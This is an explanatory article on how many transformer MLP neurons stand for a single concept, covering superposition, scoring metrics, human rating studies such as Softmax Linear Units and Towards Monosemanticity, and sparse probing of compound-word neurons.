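# How many MLP neurons in transformer language models stand for a single concept

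## What a single-concept neuron is and what it takes to count them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Almost all current large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. MLPs hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

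Each MLP contains hundreds or thousands of neurons. Some activate on something a person can name, such as text in French. Many others activate on several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can follow, care how common the nameable neurons are because if most neurons were nameable, they could understand a network one neuron at a time.

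### Where the neuron sits

A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text, the residual stream. Every block reads from this vector and adds its own output back to it. Write x for what the MLP reads (the residual stream after a normalising step). The MLP then computes

W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, b_in and b_out are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. One common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Another is GELU, a smoothed version that lets small negative values through.

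A neuron is one coordinate of the vector σ(W_in x + b_in). Neuron i multiplies x by its own row wᵢ of W_in, adds its offset and applies σ:

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The number aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when aᵢ is clearly above zero. The neuron adds aᵢ times the i-th column of W_out to the output. So the row determines which inputs make the neuron fire, and the column determines how its firing affects the rest of the model. The models that Gurnee and colleagues studied range from 70 million parameters, with about 12,000 such neurons, to 6.9 billion parameters, with about 524,000.

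There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. The blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into the neighbouring matrices, and get a model with the same outputs but different coordinates. This does not work in the MLP's hidden layer, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45°, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and points out that it makes alignment between neurons and concepts plausible but does not guarantee it.

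The contrast is slightly less clear in trained models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found extreme values concentrated in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate of its updates separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the suspicion by noting that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

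### Features, and why neurons share them

Researchers have not agreed on how to define a feature, or concept, that a neuron might stand for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". It could be a property that people understand, but that would exclude real properties people don't yet understand. Or it could be a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards this last definition, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem for counting, because every feature would by definition have its own neuron in some larger model, and a low count could only mean that the model studied was too small.

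Counting single-concept neurons requires the definition of a feature based on human understanding. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. Under this definition, a neuron may track one real regularity that nobody has managed to name, and a human judge then won't count it as monosemantic. Nobody knows how many such neurons there are.

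In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. This forces polysemanticity. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 5,000 features, each of which drives at least one neuron, the average neuron responds to at least five features. Language can supply that many features. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and if only one pair in a thousand has a meaning of its own, as "hot dog" does, there are 2.5 million such pairs.

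But the argument fixes only the average number of features per neuron. In the same layer, 900 neurons could have one feature each while the other 100 shared the remaining 4,100. (The usual theory is that common and important features get their own neurons.) Superposition is therefore compatible with almost any share of monosemantic neurons below 100%, so the share has to be measured.

Features can share neurons because a feature can be a direction across many neurons instead of a single axis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, at 120° to one another. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel to zero, the same result as when no feature is active.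 The scheme works well as long as features seldom occur together, and most features of text are rare.

However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate them by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemanticity can arise, using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

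Studies in this literature often use two tools, sparse autoencoders and ablation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature. Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation, usually to zero, and measuring how much worse the model predicts. It tests whether the model uses the neuron, which can't be determined just from how closely the neuron's firing matches a concept.

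### Scoring the fit between a neuron and a concept

In an invented example, a sample of 10,000 tokens includes 200 weather words. A neuron fires on 250 of the tokens, 150 of which are weather words.

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 150 / 250 = 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases that the neuron fires on, here 150 / 200 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values, so a neuron with precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. Plain accuracy is no use for rare concepts, because a neuron that never fired would have 98% accuracy on this sample.

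Precision also depends heavily on the mix of text. The invented neuron fires wrongly on 100 of 9,800 other tokens, about 1%. On a test set of 500 weather words and 500 other tokens, it would fire correctly 375 times and wrongly about five times, which raises precision from 0.60 to 0.99 without changing the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem in a neuron that scored an F1 above 0.95 at detecting the titles of scientific papers. In raw counts, less than half of its firings were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

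(The names can trip a reader up. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ask how well a description predicts the neuron, whereas Gurnee and colleagues ask how well the neuron predicts the concept. What is precision here is recall in their paper, and the other way round.)

Precision, recall and F1 need a cut-off for firing and ignore strength above it. Pearson correlation uses the strengths. For activations aᵢ and concept labels cᵢ over a set of tokens, with means ā and c̄, it is

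r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²)

and it runs from −1 to 1. Let six tokens have the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A neuron with activations 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 gets r = 0.89. A neuron with activations 4, 3, 2, 4, 0, 0 gets r = 0.50. Both have precision 0.75 and recall 1, and the whole difference is that the false firing is weak in one and strong in the other. The same formula can compare a neuron with a neuron in another model, or with activations that someone has guessed from a written description.

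### What a counter has to decide

Even with the formulas fixed, anyone who wants to report "x% of neurons are monosemantic" has to make several choices first.

One choice is whether to look at the strongest activations or all of them. The two can differ a good deal even for units that researchers regard as clean. Bricken and colleagues describe a direction, found with a sparse autoencoder, that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 25% of the tokens where the direction is barely active and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. They argue for giving strong activations more weight because these move the model's predictions more. But the weak activations may not be noise. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a single neuron's range, so a reader who sees only the top examples can be badly misled about what the neuron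 responds to.

A test for a single-concept neuron can measure precision (whether the neuron fires only for the concept) or recall (whether it fires whenever the concept occurs). Bricken and colleagues put more weight on precision for ruling out polysemanticity, which seems right, since a neuron that fires on a third of French words and nothing else may just be a neuron for French nouns. Low precision is harder to interpret because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, it fits both a polysemantic neuron and a neuron for one broader concept. Recall still matters for choosing the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats, in a set that also has a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every firing fits both "pet" and "animal", and only the neuron's failure to fire on the other three animals shows that "animal" is too broad.

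Another problem is that no sample can prove that a neuron "fires only for" one concept. If a neuron also responds to something that appears once in ten million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't call their best candidates proven. This problem biases any count upward.

Deciding what counts as one concept is the least technical choice in counting these neurons, and perhaps the most consequential. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, raise the case of a neuron that fires for "bank" both as a lender and as a riverside. It stands for two concepts if they are defined by meaning, but only one if they are defined by spelling. Oikarinen and colleagues accept composite concepts such as "water OR river" as legitimate descriptions. This is sensible for scoring descriptions but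 doesn't work for counting, because with enough ORs every neuron stands for a single concept. Researchers therefore have to decide when a list is too broad to be one concept, and there seems to be no principled way to do so.

The last choice about the individual neuron is whether to judge it by its inputs or its outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that activates mainly on text about business competition and, when amplified, makes the model more likely to produce words about war. The two are related (trade war, bidding war), but you couldn't predict either one from the other.

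The weather neuron can illustrate all of this with a few more invented details. Of its 100 false firings, 60 are on figurative uses, such as "a storm of protest", and 40 are on tokens in football scores. Only 80 of its firings exceed an activation of 5, of which 78 are on weather words and two are on figurative uses. Its 20 strongest firings are all on weather words. When it fires, it raises the probability of "damage", "victims" and "insurance". Any rule that needs a threshold uses 90%.

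| Rule | Result | Single-concept? |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest firings share the concept | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Precision above an activation of 5 | 78 of 80 (0.98) | Yes |
| Precision over all firings | 150 of 250 (0.60) | No |
| The same, with figurative uses counted as weather | 210 of 250 (0.84) | No, though yes with a bar of 80% |
| Recall over all weather words | 150 of 200 (0.75) | No |
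| Words that the neuron promotes | damage, victims, insurance | Yes, but the concept is disaster |

None of these verdicts is a mistake. The football scores are real, and so is the fact that they barely move the neuron.

The percentage also depends on whether the denominator includes dead neurons, which never activate on a large and varied sample of text. If 400 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead and 60 of the rest pass the single-concept test, the share is 6% of all neurons or 10% of the live ones. Under ReLU, a dead neuron's activation is exactly zero on every token. GELU almost never gives an exact zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold. Sample size matters too, because a neuron for a concept that occurs once in a hundred million tokens will probably look dead in a sample of ten million. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activated supposedly dead features of sparse autoencoders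 by starting from the words those features promote instead of searching through more text.

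## Human readers judging neurons by their strongest activations

The most direct way to find out what a neuron stands for is to read the passages on which it fires most strongly. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic did this for 660 neurons. They counted single-concept neurons mainly to evaluate an activation function they had designed to make neurons easier to interpret, and they included ordinary models for comparison. About 35% of the neurons in the ordinary models passed their test.

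### The softmax linear unit

GELU treats each neuron separately, whereas the softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons of a layer compete. Write u for the vector of numbers that reaches the activation function. Then

SoLU(u)ᵢ = uᵢ × exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The fraction is the softmax of u, a set of positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest entries. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that strongly activates one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it, so training favors putting features on single neurons.

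SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a whole vector to a standard size, directly after the activation function. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary ones, but the LayerNorm may have partly defeated SoLU's purpose. LayerNorm gives the same output for a vector and for the same vector shrunk a hundredfold, so a feature spread over many neurons can pass through SoLU as a faint pattern and come out of the LayerNorm at full strength. The researchers suspected that their models were "smuggling" features through in this way. They interpreted activations from before the LayerNorm, where such features are hard to see.

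### Twenty snippets and two minutes

Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. For each neuron, the rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red showed how strongly it fired on each token. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples, so a rule could be very narrow or very broad.

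The raters judged 60 randomly chosen neurons from a standard model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The largest models had about 50 billion parameters. Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. The neurons appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which model each one came from.

| Neurons rated | Marked interpretable | 95% interval |
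|---|---|---|
| Standard models, 1 to 40 layers (240) | about 35% | 29–41% |
| SoLU models, 1 to 40 layers (240) | about 60% | 54–66% |
| Standard model, 64 layers (60) | 33% | 23–46% |
| SoLU model, 64 layers (60) | 42% | 30–54% |

The model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model of the same size.

The intervals in the table aren't from the paper. They follow from the sample sizes by a standard formula, the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share and n the number of neurons, the interval is

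(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 20 neurons out of 60 this gives (0.365 ± 0.124) / 1.064, or 23% to 46%. A sample of 60 can therefore tell a third from a tenth, but not from a quarter.

The overall gain from SoLU is too large to be chance. The smaller gain at 64 layers is harder to read, because it comes down to 25 neurons against 20. The same kind of calculation puts the true difference anywhere between a loss of 9 points and a gain of 26, which just about includes the gain of 25 points in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues took the drop seriously and suggested that neurons in bigger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a reader can't recognise in two minutes. (They also saw some neurons split into several narrower ones as models grew, which ought to make reading easier.)

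In the standard models, the share hardly changes from 1 layer to 64. But the sample from the 64-layer model has only 60 neurons, fewer than one per layer, so the experiment can't show whether single-concept neurons cluster in particular layers.

The raters were another source of error, which the formula doesn't cover. One of them marked only about 20% of the standard models' neurons as interpretable, against about 40% for the other two, a gap about as large as the whole sampling interval for one model. For SoLU neurons, all three were near 60%. They discussed the difference after seeing the results and concluded that the strict rater had a higher bar and was less willing to ignore small activations. If all three had applied that bar, the paper would presumably have reported 20% for standard models.

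### How the bar changes the count

In an earlier study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used a much looser criterion. They sampled ten MLP neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of these 160 neurons, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers most patterns were superficial, such as a shared last word, and in the upper layers they were more often topics.

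The students' threshold of three out of 25 examples is 12%, whereas Anthropic's raters asked for 80%. The two tests also measure different things. The students looked for any pattern at all, and the patterns they found together covered 65–80% of the examples. This result doesn't show that 100% of neurons are interpretable, or that most are polysemantic. Some of the 3.6 patterns may be unrelated concepts, but others overlap. For example, one neuron's top examples were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases".

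Readers can also find patterns in the strongest activations of something that has no special role in the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how often this happens in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They fed it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768 numbers that the final layer produces at a special token used to summarize the sentence. They call each of the 768 coordinates a neuron, but these belong to the layer's output and are not MLP neurons.

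The Quora sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences were historical statements that began with a date, and the top sentences from novels showed people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who looked at just one source would have found a clear meaning for the coordinate, but that meaning would have depended on the source.

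To test how general this was, the researchers had annotators read sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been picked. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on one coordinate, others contained those with the highest values along a random direction, which mixes all 768 coordinates, and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

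| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets or directions judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real properties of the sentences, since random sets of sentences seldom had them. But they weren't evidence that a coordinate had a meaning of its own, because a random direction produced patterns just as well. Across the four sources, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

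Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, the four sources occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the extreme sentences in one source needn't resemble those in another. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to share a theme. A few odd sentences also recur: the 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others took 48% of all the top-ten places, though the illusion persisted without them. The third cause was the annotators, one of whom found 0.56 patterns per direction while another found 1.6.

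Some coordinates do track something across different kinds of text. The researchers sorted the sentences of each source into fifths by their value on a coordinate and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. For 1.9% of coordinate–word pairs, it did in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance. But the top ten sentences are a poor guide to which coordinates are consistent in this way, or to what they track.

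It is uncertain how much of this applies to the 35%. Final-layer coordinates aren't a privileged basis in the way that MLP neurons are, so there was less reason to expect them to do better than random directions. The BERT annotators also needed a pattern to appear in only three sentences out of ten. The patterns they found in coordinates covered 6.8 on average, which would fail an 80% test. But Anthropic's raters never judged random directions in the MLP layer, so we can't tell how many neurons passed because of clumps of similar text.

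### Why the researchers lost confidence in the test

*Softmax Linear Units* already warned about weak activations. One of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body, and classified about a thousand examples of its firing, ranging from weak to strong, by whether they fitted that description. He did this both before and after the LayerNorm, and found that far more of the weak firings were unrelated to left and right after it. He did not judge the examples blind, so he could have been biased, but the result is what one would expect if features spread over many neurons were getting through as small activations.

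Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating itself. The strongest examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that neurons that passed this test would also tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations.

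A polysemantic neuron can still be rated interpretable. Suppose a neuron fires at a strength of about 10 on words for musical instruments and about 3 on legal citations, and citations are ten times as common. The 20 strongest firings will all be on instruments, so a rater will mark the neuron interpretable, even though ten of every eleven firings are on citations. Weighting the firings by strength still leaves citations with three quarters of the total activation, because there are ten citations (30 units) for every instrument word (10 units).

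SoLU encourages this arrangement because it preserves large activations and shrinks small ones. A SoLU model could score well if each neuron had one feature that activated it strongly and others hidden among its weaker activations. The later note therefore weakens the 60% figure for SoLU models more than the 35% figure for standard models. The test may still be a rough guide for standard models, since nobody designed them to do well on it. Even so, most of the errors the test is likely to make raise the count. The main exception is when a neuron has a real but subtle meaning that a reader misses in two minutes.

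The test also has a problem unrelated to SoLU. Raters see few of the inputs on which a neuron doesn't fire, so they can't tell when a label is too broad, as "animal" was for the neuron that fired only on dogs and cats. If 70% of a neuron's top firings are on jazz and another 15% are on other music, "jazz" fails the 80% rule and "music" passes, even if the neuron doesn't fire on almost any other writing about music. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label by making a correct label too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Scoring only the strongest activations failed this test, while F1 and Pearson correlation passed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same objection to human ratings and replaces them with the correlation between a description and a neuron's activations over all inputs.

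### Ratings across the whole range of activation

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's next large study of the question, Bricken and colleagues tried to correct the reliance on top examples. They studied a one-layer model whose MLP has 512 ReLU neurons, using a sparse autoencoder that had learned 4,096 directions, called features, from the neurons' activations. They wanted to know whether the features were easier to interpret than the neurons.

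They divided the activation range of each neuron or feature, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from all of them, so that moderate and weak firings counted as much as the strongest. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated the examples without knowing whether they came from a neuron or a feature. He first formed an interpretation from examples across the whole range, together with the tokens that the unit made more likely to come next. He then scored single intervals against that interpretation:

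| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the tokens with high activation fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit promotes fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, does the size of the effect separate them from those that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because full marks on the question about promoted tokens leave no points to award on the next question. The researchers regarded anything that scored above 8 as quite interpretable. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median interval from a feature scored 12.

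A gap of 12 points out of 14 is hard to attribute to flaws in the comparison. The researchers slightly favoured the features by leaving out 460 of the 4,096 because they were dead or almost never fired, but excluding 11% couldn't have moved the median far. The bigger weakness is that all the ratings came from one person, who was also an author. He didn't know which units were neurons, but he might well have been able to guess after a few dozen examples, because features fire much more selectively. On random text, the average feature was inactive on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on only 54%.

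Those percentages also help explain the zeros. A neuron that is active on nearly half of all tokens can't stand only for a rare concept such as base64 (a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits), whatever its strongest activations look like. The neuron in this model that most closely followed base64 strings also fired on code, HTML tags and parts of web addresses. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in the one-layer SoLU model that appeared to fire only on base64.

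The researchers also rated features from a copy of the model whose weights they had shuffled at random to erase what it had learned. Many of these features scored 0. A second group scored higher, though still below the trained model's features. Many features of the shuffled model were easy to describe because they fired on just one token, such as "file" or "nature". So a rater can give a unit a sensible description even if the unit did not come from training.

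A median of 0 is compatible with 35% of neurons being interpretable, because it means only that at least half of the rated neurons got no points. The rest could include enough clean neurons to make up 35% of the total, or almost none. The two studies also used different models. Bricken and colleagues' model has only 512 neurons, so it has less room than a large model for neurons that each represent a single feature, and it uses ReLU, whereas the standard models of 2022 presumably used GELU.

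The second study does undermine the inference that a neuron stands for a theme because its top examples share it. Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples, but their lower activations show that they are not. Even for features, the interpretation fitted the stronger activation intervals better than the weaker ones. By then, they had also given up on the approach behind SoLU. They had trained models in which neurons usually fired one at a time, which should leave no room for superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

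## Neurons for compound words: a perfect probe on a neuron with many meanings

Anthropic's raters started with a neuron and looked for a concept that fitted it. Gurnee and colleagues instead started with more than 100 concepts and searched for neurons that detect them, using a method they call sparse probing. The concepts fell into ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech, facts about people and compound words. They searched seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order.

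The compound words matter most for counting single-concept neurons, because a neuron could pass the test for a compound word almost perfectly and still respond to a great many other things.

### How a sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal activations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. When k = 1, the probe predicts "yes" or "no" depending on which side of a cut-off one neuron's activation falls.

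Probing starts with a labelled dataset, and the hard part is choosing the negative examples. Suppose the concept is "politician". If every example is a person's name, the probe may pick out a neuron for politics in general, because the data has no negative examples about parties or elections. If the negative examples are random tokens, it may pick out a neuron for people, because few random tokens are names. For properties of a whole passage, such as its language, the researchers averaged each neuron's activations over the passage, but averaging hides whether a neuron responds to French in general or only to French nouns.

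Next comes the choice of neurons. A layer of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 8,192 of them, which makes about 92 billion possible sets of three, so nobody can try them all. The simplest shortcut is the mean difference. If P is the set of positive examples, N the set of negative ones and aᵢⱼ the activation of neuron j on example i, the neuron's score is

sⱼ = (1/|P|) Σ_{i in P} aᵢⱼ − (1/|N|) Σ_{i in N} aᵢⱼ

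and the k neurons with the largest differences go into the probe. Adaptive thresholding instead trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats until k are left. Unlike the mean difference, it can notice that two neurons carry the same information. Optimal sparse probing looks for the set of k neurons that is provably best on the training data. It is slow, so the researchers gave it only the 50 most promising neurons in a layer and one minute per run, and it often ran out of time.

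Whichever way they chose the neurons, they then trained a new logistic regression on those neurons alone:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁a₁ + … + βₖaₖ)))

They weighted the examples so that the positive and negative classes counted equally in training, and computed F1 on examples they had held back. These are the averages over all models and concepts, using the best layer in each case:

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds per run |
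|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.83 | 0.90 | 53 |

The crude method does about as well as the exact one. The row for random neurons is a more useful baseline for judging the rest. A probe that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 0.33 on a dataset with 20% positive examples, and comparing the random neurons with that score shows that even arbitrary neurons carry some information about most of these concepts. An F1 of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is specifically related to a concept.

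### Twenty-one phrases

"Social security" and "hot dog" are each two tokens that together have their own meaning. Tokenisers also split single words, so "Harvard" without a space before it becomes "Har" and "vard". Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the early layers of a language model "de-tokenize" their input by joining such pieces into more useful units. Because the number of useful units might be enormous, the early layers seemed a likely place to find superposition.

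Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most common two-word sequences in a large collection of text and discarded those in which one word made the other easy to guess (a probability of 0.3 or more). They then hand-picked 21 of the remaining phrases whose meaning differs clearly from that of their parts, such as "prime factors", "blood pressure", "living room" and "social security". For each phrase, they planned a dataset of 2,000 passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by something else. Each passage was 24 tokens long, and the probe used the activations on the last token. A neuron that responded to "security" regardless of the word before it, or to any word after "social", would therefore fail to single out "social security".

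Many single neurons separated the examples almost perfectly. None of them can be in the first layer, because Pythia's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so a first-layer neuron depends only on the current token and can't detect a pair. Based on this separation alone, the researchers could have reported a neuron for each of the 21 phrases.

They then recorded the same neurons over 300 million tokens of ordinary text. The neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", a fragment of "International Covenant". The labelled data couldn't have revealed this, because every negative example for "prime factors" contained "prime" or "factors".

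Reading the top examples would also have failed. Over a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest firings were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", and that 80% is enough to pass the rule that Anthropic's raters used. Probing would have led to the label "prime factors" and reading the top examples to "German words in Schönhe-", both with good scores.

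In the probes, all the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which is a weak hint that they respond to more than the concept under test. It is weak because, with 20% positive examples, weighting the two classes equally makes each positive example count four times as much as a negative one, and that alone pushes a probe towards recall.

### How three ambiguous neurons make one clear signal

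If a neuron fires on thousands of phrases, its activation alone gives later layers little information about which phrase is present. Several such neurons together can identify a phrase if it is the only one they all fire on. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fired on "social security" and mostly did not fire on pairs with only one of the two words. Each neuron also fired on other text, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample.

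Invented activations show how this works:

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| social studies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| national security | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| unrelated phrase 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| unrelated phrase 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

No cut-off on a single neuron is reliable. An unrelated phrase activates both A and B more strongly than "social security" does, and a cut-off on C would fail once another unrelated phrase activated it strongly. A cut-off of 11 on the sum works for all five.

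The scheme depends on phrases being mutually exclusive. Exactly one two-token sequence ends at each token, so "social security" and "prime factors" can never be present at the same position. If each phrase drives three of a layer's 8,192 neurons at strength 1, and no two phrases share more than one neuron, then a phrase gives a sum of 3 on its own three neurons and any other phrase gives at most 1. If phrases could coincide, three other phrases might each excite one of those neurons, and the sum would also be 3.

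This toy arrangement also shows that a layer doesn't need nearly as many neurons as phrases. A layer of 8,192 neurons has about 33.5 million pairs of neurons, and each phrase's trio uses up three pairs, so up to 11 million phrases could fit. Each neuron would then respond to about 4,000 phrases. Nobody has shown that a real model packs phrases this tightly.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the same trade-off with on-off neurons. Four of them can distinguish 16 objects if only one object is present at a time, but can represent only four features if the features can occur in any combination.

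Gurnee and colleagues give two more reasons why phrases are easy to hold in superposition. One is that phrases cause only the easier of two types of error. When feature A is present and B is absent, the model has to ignore a weak false reading of B, which a threshold can do. When both are present, it has to distinguish "A and B" from "A at double strength", which is much harder. If two independent features each occur on 1% of tokens, exactly one is present on about 2% of tokens and both on only 0.01%. Two different phrases can't end at the same token, so they are never both present.

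The other reason is that a phrase is sharply defined. A neuron can detect "social security" from just the current token and the one before, so it can activate much more strongly on that phrase than on near matches. Evidence that a text is in French, by contrast, builds up from many small clues, which may be why languages seem to have dedicated neurons.

The polysemanticity could come from superposition or just from rotated features, so the researchers tested whether individual neurons were special. They mixed a layer's activations with a random matrix and ran single-unit probes on the mixtures. In the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, the best 50 neurons predicted compound words better than the best 50 mixtures, so the neurons aren't just an arbitrary set of axes. For each phrase, one to five neurons usually stood out, though all 50 had high F1 scores. The task was easy enough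 for many units to do well, and the researchers think it understated the difference.

The claim that there are more features than neurons rests on plausibility. GPT-3, with about 5 million neurons, has probably learned the names of more people than that. The claim seems right for language models in general, but nobody listed more features than neurons in the layers studied. Counting single-concept neurons doesn't depend on this claim, because the compound-word neurons are polysemantic whether the cause is superposition or rotation.

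### Large weights and negative offsets

Twenty-one phrases are a small sample, and the researchers looked for a sign of superposition that they could measure in every neuron. They began with an idealised case like the one with three features at 120°, but with n features spaced evenly around a circle of radius α. Only one feature is ever present, and a ReLU neuron reads out each one. The neuron for feature j then receives α² cos(2πd/n) + b when the active feature is d places away on the circle. For the right neuron to output 1 and its nearest neighbours 0, we need

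α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With 5 features, α is 1.2 and b is −0.45. With 10, they are 2.3 and −4.2, and with 100, they are 22.5 and about −506. As more features share the circle, the weights must be larger to distinguish neighbouring features, and the offset must be more negative to suppress the wrong ones.

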